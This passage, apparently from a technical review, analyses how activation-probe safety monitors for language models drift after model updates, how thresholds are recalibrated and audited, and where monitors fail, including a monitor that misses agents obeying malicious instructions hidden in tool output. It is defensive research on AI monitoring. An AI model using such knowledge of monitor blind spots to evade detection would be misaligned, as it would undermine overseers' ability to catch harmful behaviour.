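If the old scores were normally distributed, about 75 of the 1,000 were at least that high, so the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 7.5%. The shift alone would have raised it to 4.2%, and the wider spread alone to 2.6%. If harmful scores change in the same way, their mean rises from 3 to 4.2 and detection rises from 75% to 94%, while AUROC stays at 0.983.

Before scoring the second group of updates, Shire and Kim registered a prediction that this model would be accurate to within a factor of 1.5 in at least 80% of cells. It was that accurate in 90.5% of the 63 cells, which covered seven layers for each of the nine updates. A model that used only the shift in the mean achieved 73.0%.

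Many of those cells were easy to predict because their false-positive rates had barely changed. In the 22 cells where the rate moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model was accurate in 17 and the shift-only model in 9. The advantage was larger in the first group of updates, where the two-moment model was accurate in 103 of the 120 cells where the rate moved and the shift-only model in 32. Updates therefore often changed the spread of the benign scores as well as their average.

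The model does not predict the effect of an update, because it needs the mean and standard deviation measured after the update. It also uses no harmful prompts, so it could succeed even if the harmful signal were weaker.

### Checking a monitor without new labels

The same two numbers give a quick check after an update. An operator keeps the benign prompts that set the original threshold and runs them through the new model. The estimated change in the false-positive rate is

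G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

The check raises a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example above, G is 7.5. The operator needs no new labels because the stored prompts are already known to be benign. Unlike the two-moment model, this formula assumes normal scores.

Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 cells, which covered every second layer in the first group of updates. They counted a cell as damaged if its false-positive rate on separate benign prompts had at least doubled or halved.

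| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, using Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate, G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The formula did no better overall than counting how many stored prompts exceed the threshold, but it has an advantage when there are few prompts. With 200 prompts, only about two exceed a 1% threshold before the update, so the count is very noisy, while the formula's mean and standard deviation use all 200. In Shire and Kim's tests with 200 prompts, the formula distinguished damaged from undamaged cells better than the count did.

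The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of scores before and after the update. It detected slightly more of the damage but also flagged nearly half of the undamaged cells, because scores can change in many ways that barely affect the false-positive rate.

General measures of similarity between two models' activations also proved unreliable. One common measure, which runs from 0 to 1, was at least 0.993 at every layer between the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, yet the false-positive rate tripled.

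Shire and Kim's fine-tunes of Mistral 7B show that a shift in activations can affect a probe's false-positive rate even when only a small part of the shift lies along the probe's direction. They trained some adapters on general instructions and others on safety data, and measured how far the average benign activation moved. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the safety datasets, the shift was almost at right angles to the probe's direction (cosine 0.041), but it was so large that its component along that direction was about 2.1, in units of each entry's standard deviation. For general instructions, the component was about −0.04. The false-positive rate was typically wrong by a factor of about 10 after the safety fine-tune and 1.6 after the general one.

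Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side that the probe associates with harm. If so, an update meant to make a model safer would also be more likely to disturb its monitor. However, each result comes from a single training run on one model.

A check that uses only benign prompts, such as G, cannot reveal a weaker harmful signal. Operators therefore also need to run old labelled harmful prompts through the new model and compare its detection with the old model's at the threshold in use. Someone who controls an update or the stored reference prompts could hide a loss of detection from these checks, so operators should protect those prompts and keep some labelled harmful prompts private.

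### Resetting the threshold or realigning the activations

The simplest repair is to score the stored benign prompts with the updated model and set a new threshold. When Shire and Kim did this for the first nine cells, the average false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.02 times its target. The probe stayed the same, and the repair took one pass of 1,000 prompts through the model.

Detection did not always return to its old level after the reset. For Mistral's base-to-chat update, it fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% after the reset on the first dataset, and from 71.3% to 62.6% on the second. The update had therefore also reduced the separation between benign and harmful prompts, although the AUROCs fell by only 0.006 and 0.004. In the other seven cells, detection stayed close to its old level or rose above it.

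*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) also tests threshold resets, using a frozen probe on fine-tuned versions of a model. The resets used 100 benign prompts and targeted a 5% false positive rate. The rate on new benign prompts was 4% to 9%, a range that chance could largely explain with so few calibration prompts. Accuracy on a balanced test ranged from 50.0% to 84.8% before the reset and from 59.5% to 85.0% after it. At 59.5% accuracy and a false positive rate near the target, the probe caught only about a quarter of harmful prompts. Most of the problem in this worst case was the probe's poor separation of harmful and benign prompts, not the position of the threshold.

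An operator without stored prompts might use live traffic instead, finding the old threshold's rank among last month's scores and putting the new threshold at the same rank among this month's. Shire and Kim found that this method worked if the share of harmful traffic stayed the same. When that share rose from 1% to 5%, the method treated the extra harmful prompts as a general rise in scores and set the threshold too high. The false-positive rate then fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and on one dataset the monitor caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts.

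Realignment can restore a ranking that an update has damaged, but it doesn't necessarily put scores back on their old scale. Shire and Kim tested two kinds of map on 27 updates, made up of the 18 headline cells and nine of their own fine-tunes. One map was a ridge regression. The other, Procrustes, was limited to rotations and reflections after centring the activations. AUROC stayed high with both, but with the old threshold the false-positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 with Procrustes.

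The two-moment model accounted for the errors that remained after the Procrustes map, so the mapped scores still had the wrong mean or spread. A developer who realigns a monitor should therefore set a new threshold afterwards. There was little reason to realign in these 27 cases, because the model updates had preserved the ranking.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map by giving their probe the angles between a prompt's activation and the activations of several hundred fixed reference prompts, or anchors. After an update, the developer runs the anchors through the new model and measures the angles again. The angles stay the same if the update rotates all activations together or multiplies their lengths by the same factor, but they change if it adds the same vector to each activation.

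Bakker and Louizos quantised or fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models and found that these probes kept more of their AUROC than standard probes did. They did not test whether a fixed threshold kept its false-positive rate. A developer would still have to check this, because adding the same vector to every activation changes the angles.

### Why the two studies reach different results

Duan found that fine-tuning often damages a probe's ranking, while Shire and Kim found almost no damage to ranking but large errors at the threshold. These findings are compatible because they concern different failures. A probe may rank harmful and benign prompts poorly if its direction no longer matches the updated activations. Even when the direction still works, the threshold can be misplaced because all the scores have shifted or spread out. One update can cause both failures, as Mistral's base-to-chat update did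 to a small extent.

The studies differ on how often ranking gets worse. Shire and Kim's own LoRA fine-tunes changed AUROC by a median of −0.009, compared with −0.037 in Duan's LoRA cells. Shire and Kim write that they can't explain the difference, because the models, data, tasks and amount of fine-tuning all differed.

Some of Shire and Kim's other results suggest that probe design matters. They used the layer with the best AUROC before the update, while Duan reported on six fixed layers. At other layers, Shire and Kim's probes lost up to 0.106 of AUROC, and up to 0.157 with a weaker penalty on large weights during training. They also averaged activations over many tokens, while Duan read only the last one. In the test where Shire and Kim read the last token, one probe lost 0.048, just short of Duan's cutoff for a large drop. Finally, they trained each probe on 3,200 prompts, while Duan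 used about 600 at most. A probe trained on fewer examples may depend more on details of the activations that fine-tuning changes easily.

A developer can test for both failures by running the stored benign prompts and old labelled harmful prompts through the updated model. If AUROC and detection at a reset threshold are close to their old values, resetting the threshold is enough. If either has fallen noticeably, the next step is to realign or retrain the probe and then set the threshold again. Nobody appears to have measured false positives at a fixed threshold in the fine-tuned models where Duan found the largest losses, so how often the two failures occur together is unknown.

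## Audits: testing a locked threshold with enough data and the right unit

Most of the error rates so far count single prompts or answers, but in practice a false alarm often disrupts a whole task. An agent that plans a trip may go through dozens of checks, and a single alarm can stop it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* accounts for this in its audits of monitors by defining in advance what counts as one case. It then sets each threshold on separate benign cases and locks it before measuring the error rates on test data.

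### From one check to a whole task

Suppose a monitor flags a share p of benign checks, and a benign task includes n of them. If the checks are independent, the task escapes an alarm only when every check does, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Checks per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign tasks with a false alarm, at 5% per check | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

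Checks within one task usually share a topic and much of their text, so they are rarely independent. If each check has a 5% false-positive rate, the rate per task with ten checks could be as low as 5%, if the same few tasks set off every check, or as high as 50%, if no task sets off more than one. Measuring the rate per check more precisely does not narrow this range. To control the rate per task, the operator has to take the highest score in each benign task and set the threshold on those maxima.

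A 5% false-alarm rate over ten independent checks allows only 0.51% per check. In the theory section's example, this would raise the threshold from 1.64 to 2.57 benign standard deviations. If only one of the ten checks contains the harmful signal, its chance of raising an alarm falls from 91% to 67% at a strength of 3, and from 44% to 14% at a strength of 1.5. Adjusting the threshold for many checks therefore reduces detection proportionally more for weak signals.

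### Why a 5% budget needs 59 benign cases

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) ran 1,000 simulations of the usual way of setting a threshold, with a target false-positive rate of 5%. The true rate was above 5% in about half of the runs, because the benign scores in the sample happened to be a little low.

An operator who wants more confidence can put the threshold at a higher-ranked calibration score. Let q be the score that exactly a share α of all benign cases exceed, so that any threshold below q gives too many false alarms. The highest of m independent calibration scores is below q only if all m of them are, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping that probability to at most δ requires

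m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a 5% budget at 95% confidence, both α and δ are 0.05. The formula gives 58.4, so the operator needs at least 59 cases. At the same confidence, the minimum is 29 cases for a 10% budget and 299 for a 1% budget. With fewer cases, even the highest calibration score is not a safe enough threshold.

With more cases, the operator can use a lower-ranked score. The r-th highest score is below q only if fewer than r scores exceed q, and the number that do follows a binomial distribution:

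P(true rate > α) = Σⱼ₌₀ʳ⁻¹ C(m, j) · αʲ · (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ

The operator sets the threshold at the rth highest score from benign cases, using the largest r for which the probability that the true false-alarm rate exceeds its budget is at most 5%. With 100 cases and a 5% false-alarm budget, that probability is 0.6% for the highest score, 3.7% for the second highest and 11.8% for the third, so the threshold goes at the second highest. This calculation works for any distribution of scores. If the monitor raises an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold, tied scores can lower the probability of exceeding the budget but cannot raise it.

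The extra confidence lowers detection somewhat. With 1,000 honest answers and a 1% budget, the shop from the first section would raise its threshold from the tenth-highest score to the fifth-highest. The expected false-positive rate would then be about 0.5%, and at that rate detection in the theory section's example falls from 75% to 66%.

Factory inspection has the same problem. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, calculated that 150 images of normal products are too few to support a false-alarm budget below 1.98%. One of Deng's detectors had an average AUROC of 0.974 and caught 70.7% of small defects at a 10% budget. Across three splits of the data, its AUROC varied by about 0.006, while its detection rate for small defects ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

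### Four settings with locked thresholds

The alarm-policy audit covers four prediction tasks:

- whether a message is high-stakes, using McKenzie and colleagues' data;
- whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request, before it writes anything;
- whether an agent running on Qwen2.5 7B will obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, using the AgentDojo benchmark;
- whether a web agent will fail its task, using ST-WebAgentBench.

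The table shows the results for monitors that combine activations with features of the visible text.

| Setting | Benign calibration cases | AUROC | 5% budget: caught | 5% budget: false alarms | 10% budget: caught | 10% budget: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Hidden instructions | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
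| Web-agent failures | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

No monitor met the preset minimum of catching 80% of cases at both budgets. Adding activations to the text features still raised detection at the 5% budget by 26 percentage points for high-stakes messages and 11 for refusals.

### Too little calibration data

The web-agent setting had 23 independent benign cases for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10% false-positive budget. The audit therefore set no threshold, although the activation-only probe had an AUROC of 0.874. A monitor with no usable threshold raises no alarms, and someone could carelessly report that as a false-positive rate of zero.

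In the audit's best-known result, an AUROC of 0.957 with 64% detection, the detection rate also partly reflects a shortage of calibration cases. With 69 benign calibration messages, the only threshold that qualified for the 5% budget was the highest benign score. That threshold flagged 0.7% of benign test messages, far below the budget. A larger calibration set would probably have justified a lower threshold, which would have caught more high-stakes messages.

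### Poor separation among the highest scores

The refusal monitors had plenty of calibration data. Even with the threshold set to target 5% directly, without the safety margin, the activation monitor caught only 75% of refusals. Using a larger share of the data for calibration did not solve the problem, because too many benign requests scored as high as requests the model would refuse.

Separation was worse for hidden instructions. One monitor averaged activations over the agent's whole request and had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% false-alarm budget it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. The two results are not fully comparable, because the AUROC compares single attempts while the detection rate counts cases with up to ten attempts each. A case counts as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts exceeds the threshold, which raises the threshold needed to stay within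 the budget. The sample is also small, and a monitor with a true detection rate of 9% could still have missed all 38 cases.

The monitor with the higher AUROC can even be the worse one. In an exploratory test on refusals, training a monitor to perform well at false-positive rates up to 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10% budget from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt aimed at the 5% budget failed, lowering detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

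### A changed distribution

For hidden instructions at the 10% budget, the threshold was the fifth highest of 100 benign scores, which put the false-positive rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence on the calibration data. The activation monitor flagged 14 of 75 benign test cases (18.7%), and the text and combined monitors each flagged 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the activation monitor would have had a 0.17% chance of flagging 14 or more.

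The two sets involved different user tasks, which may explain the shift. Adding calibration cases from the old tasks would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution. The same activation monitor raised no false alarms at the 5% budget, so a test at that budget alone would have missed the problem.

Results also differed between tools, which the overall rates don't show. At the 5% budget, every correct detection came from tasks in the messaging app Slack, as did both of the text monitor's false alarms. That monitor flagged 14% of benign Slack cases and 2.7% of benign cases overall.

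### How far the audit's results reach

The hidden-instruction results apply to an agent that may try each task ten times. Counting only one attempt per case and recalibrating lowered the combined monitor's false-positive rate at the 10% budget from 20.0% to 11.8%. The monitor's detection rate ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on which of the ten attempts was counted. Some of those subsets contained very few harmful cases, but results for ten attempts clearly can't be used as results for one.

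The author had also required at least 40 harmful cases for this setting and got 38, so the audit labels the data insufficient. Both agent tests used one layer of one model with 7 billion parameters. The author analyzed the messages and refusals after seeing earlier results on the same benchmarks. In the refusal data, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set, though detection on the other 762 was almost the same. The four settings were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often activation-based monitors fail.

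### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal risk control is another way to set a threshold without assuming a particular distribution of scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved that it keeps the average of a chosen loss at or below a target. The loss can be false alarms, missed detections or any bounded quantity that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. For false alarms, the operator picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

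(false alarms in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. With 59 benign calibration cases, a new benign case is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 60. If the threshold is the third highest calibration score, the new case exceeds it only if it ranks in the top three, which has a 3 in 60 chance, or 5%.

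This 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator could have drawn. The order-statistic rule would use the highest of the 59 scores, and the true rate would then exceed the 5% target only 4.8% of the time. With the third-highest score, it exceeds the target about 43% of the time. Conformal risk control needs only 19 cases for a 5% target, but with so few, the true rate exceeds the target 38% of the time. A measured rate above the target therefore does not contradict the theorem, as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) explains.

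*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of guarantee on scores from models that check another model's output as it appears. It counted at most one false alarm per safe answer or conversation, however many steps crossed the threshold. Each method kept false alarms within its guarantee, and the method that controls only the average false alarm rate caught more unsafe outputs.

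They also replaced the checking model with the writing model's own token probabilities, which are a weaker signal. At a false-alarm target of 30%, detection fell from above 90% to about 50%.

### When deployment data differ from calibration data

An operator with harmful calibration cases can bound the miss rate instead. In the theory section's example, a threshold of 1.72 misses 10% of harmful cases when the signal strength is 3, but 59% when it falls to 1.5. The theorem's guarantee does not cover the weaker cases because they are not exchangeable with the ones used for calibration.

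*ConformalGuard* (2026) limits how much the false positive rate can rise when the score distribution changes between calibration and use, and the same reasoning works for misses. If the two distributions differ by a total variation distance of ε, the error rate can rise from α to at most α + ε. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance between the distributions of harmful scores at strength 3 and strength 1.5 is 0.55, so the bound on misses rises from 10% to 65%. This bound is valid but too loose to be useful, and an operator who has never seen the weaker cases wouldn't know ε.

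If the operator knows how the mix of cases has changed, Angelopoulos and colleagues' method can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the kinds of calibration cases that are more common in use. But it needs some calibration cases of every kind, so it can't extend the guarantee to signals weaker or stronger than any in the calibration set.

Guarantees on a monitor's error rates can fail on new tasks. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict failures from the activations of models that control robots. They certified limits on both false alarms and missed early warnings. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every certified run. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of certified runs, depending on the target.

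Their method did not set a threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. A standard conformal method always set one, but met its false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks and at most 21% on new ones. Its guarantee applies to the average false-alarm rate, so many individual runs can exceed the target without violating it. That could explain the result on familiar tasks, but the result on new tasks is much harder to explain that way.

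Kotte (2026) used conformal risk control to limit errors in language models' answers in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*. When Kotte applied the same thresholds to datasets where the model's overall error rate was above the target, the thresholds failed to meet the target in 14 of 16 cases. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) points out that losing a guarantee does not itself trigger a warning.

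Some monitors adjust their thresholds continuously to keep the alarm rate on target. According to *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026), this controls false alarms under any shift, but the monitor also adapts to slow faults that resemble harmless drift. The thresholds that Shire and Kim reset using live traffic had the same weakness.

### A test by signal strength

Engineers who inspect bridges and aircraft already test how detection varies with signal strength. They inspect cracks of known size with a fixed threshold and plot the probability of detection against crack size. *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026) applies this method to an AI system. No published study appears to have done the same for an activation-based monitor, so the protocol below combines these inspection methods with the audit's rules and is not an established standard.

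The operator first chooses a measure of strength that does not depend on the probe, and uses it to sort the test cases into bands. If the probe's own score defined the bands, even a bad monitor would catch everything in the top band and nothing in the bottom one. The shop could ask readers of an answer when they expect their refund, and measure how many days too early their estimates are. If the lies in its training data misled people by 14 to 28 days, it could test four bands: under 3 days, 3 to 13, 14 to 28, and more than 28.

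More severe lies may not produce stronger signals, so the operator should also report the mean and spread of the scores in each severity band, measured in standard deviations of the benign scores. Even if the mean does not rise with severity, the detection rates still show which lies the monitor misses.

Before scoring any test case, the operator fixes the probe, layer, pooling rule and threshold. If an alarm would interrupt the whole conversation, the operator sets the threshold using the highest score in each benign conversation. For each harmful test case, the operator also writes a benign one on the same topic and of similar length. Injected signals can fill bands with few natural examples, as long as the operator reports them separately.

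Each band then gets its own detection rate and reliability check. Reliability curves need many cases, but a simpler check is to mix equal numbers of harmful and matched benign cases and see whether the average stated probability is 50%. In the theory section's example, the results would be:

| Signal strength | Caught at the 1% threshold | Average stated probability | Share actually harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
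| 1.5 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 3 (as in training) | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5 | 99% | 55% | 50% |
| All three combined | 65% | 45% | 50% |

The combined figures look tolerable because the strong cases partly offset the weak ones.

The test should include signals stronger than any in training, even though they seem easy to detect. An ASTM technical standard warns that detecting flaws of one size does not guarantee detecting larger ones. Haralambiev's "Fanatic" model illustrates that a monitor's extreme scores can lie on the wrong side of the threshold.

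### How many cases one band needs

NASA guidance refers to a test that uses 29 specimens with flaws of one size to show 90% detection with 95% confidence. The arithmetic is the same as for false alarms. A monitor that catches only 90% of cases has a 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, chance of catching all 29. If the operator wants to allow a few misses, the band needs more cases:

| Detection rate to demonstrate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
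|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 |

These are minimums, and a good monitor can easily fail such a small test. One that truly catches 95% of cases has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. To give that monitor an 80% chance of demonstrating 90% detection, the band needs about 180 cases, with up to 11 misses allowed.

The 90% and 95% figures are conventions. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) traces them to aircraft inspection and describes their basis as arbitrary. An operator could reasonably demand 90% detection of outright lies and 50% of the mildest band, if a second check is likely to catch some of the rest.

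Testing several bands also gives a poor monitor several chances to pass one by luck. With four bands at 95% confidence each, the chance of at least one undeserved pass could be almost 20%. Raising the confidence to 99% per band brings it below 4%, but a test that allows no misses then needs 44 cases per band instead of 29.

All these numbers refer to independent cases. Five rewordings of one refund question count as fewer than five, because a monitor that misses one will probably miss the others. If results within each group of five have a correlation of 0.5, 100 answers based on 20 questions provide about as much information as 33 independent ones, since 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 33. The shop would have just enough for the 29-case test, but too few for a test that allows one miss.

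Rare bands may never reach these numbers. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of tool calls by language models, had too few cases involving credentials to certify a 1% budget for them alone, so it pooled them with other high-risk cases. An operator can also merge neighbouring strength bands, but the result applies only to that mixture and could hide a failure in the weaker band.
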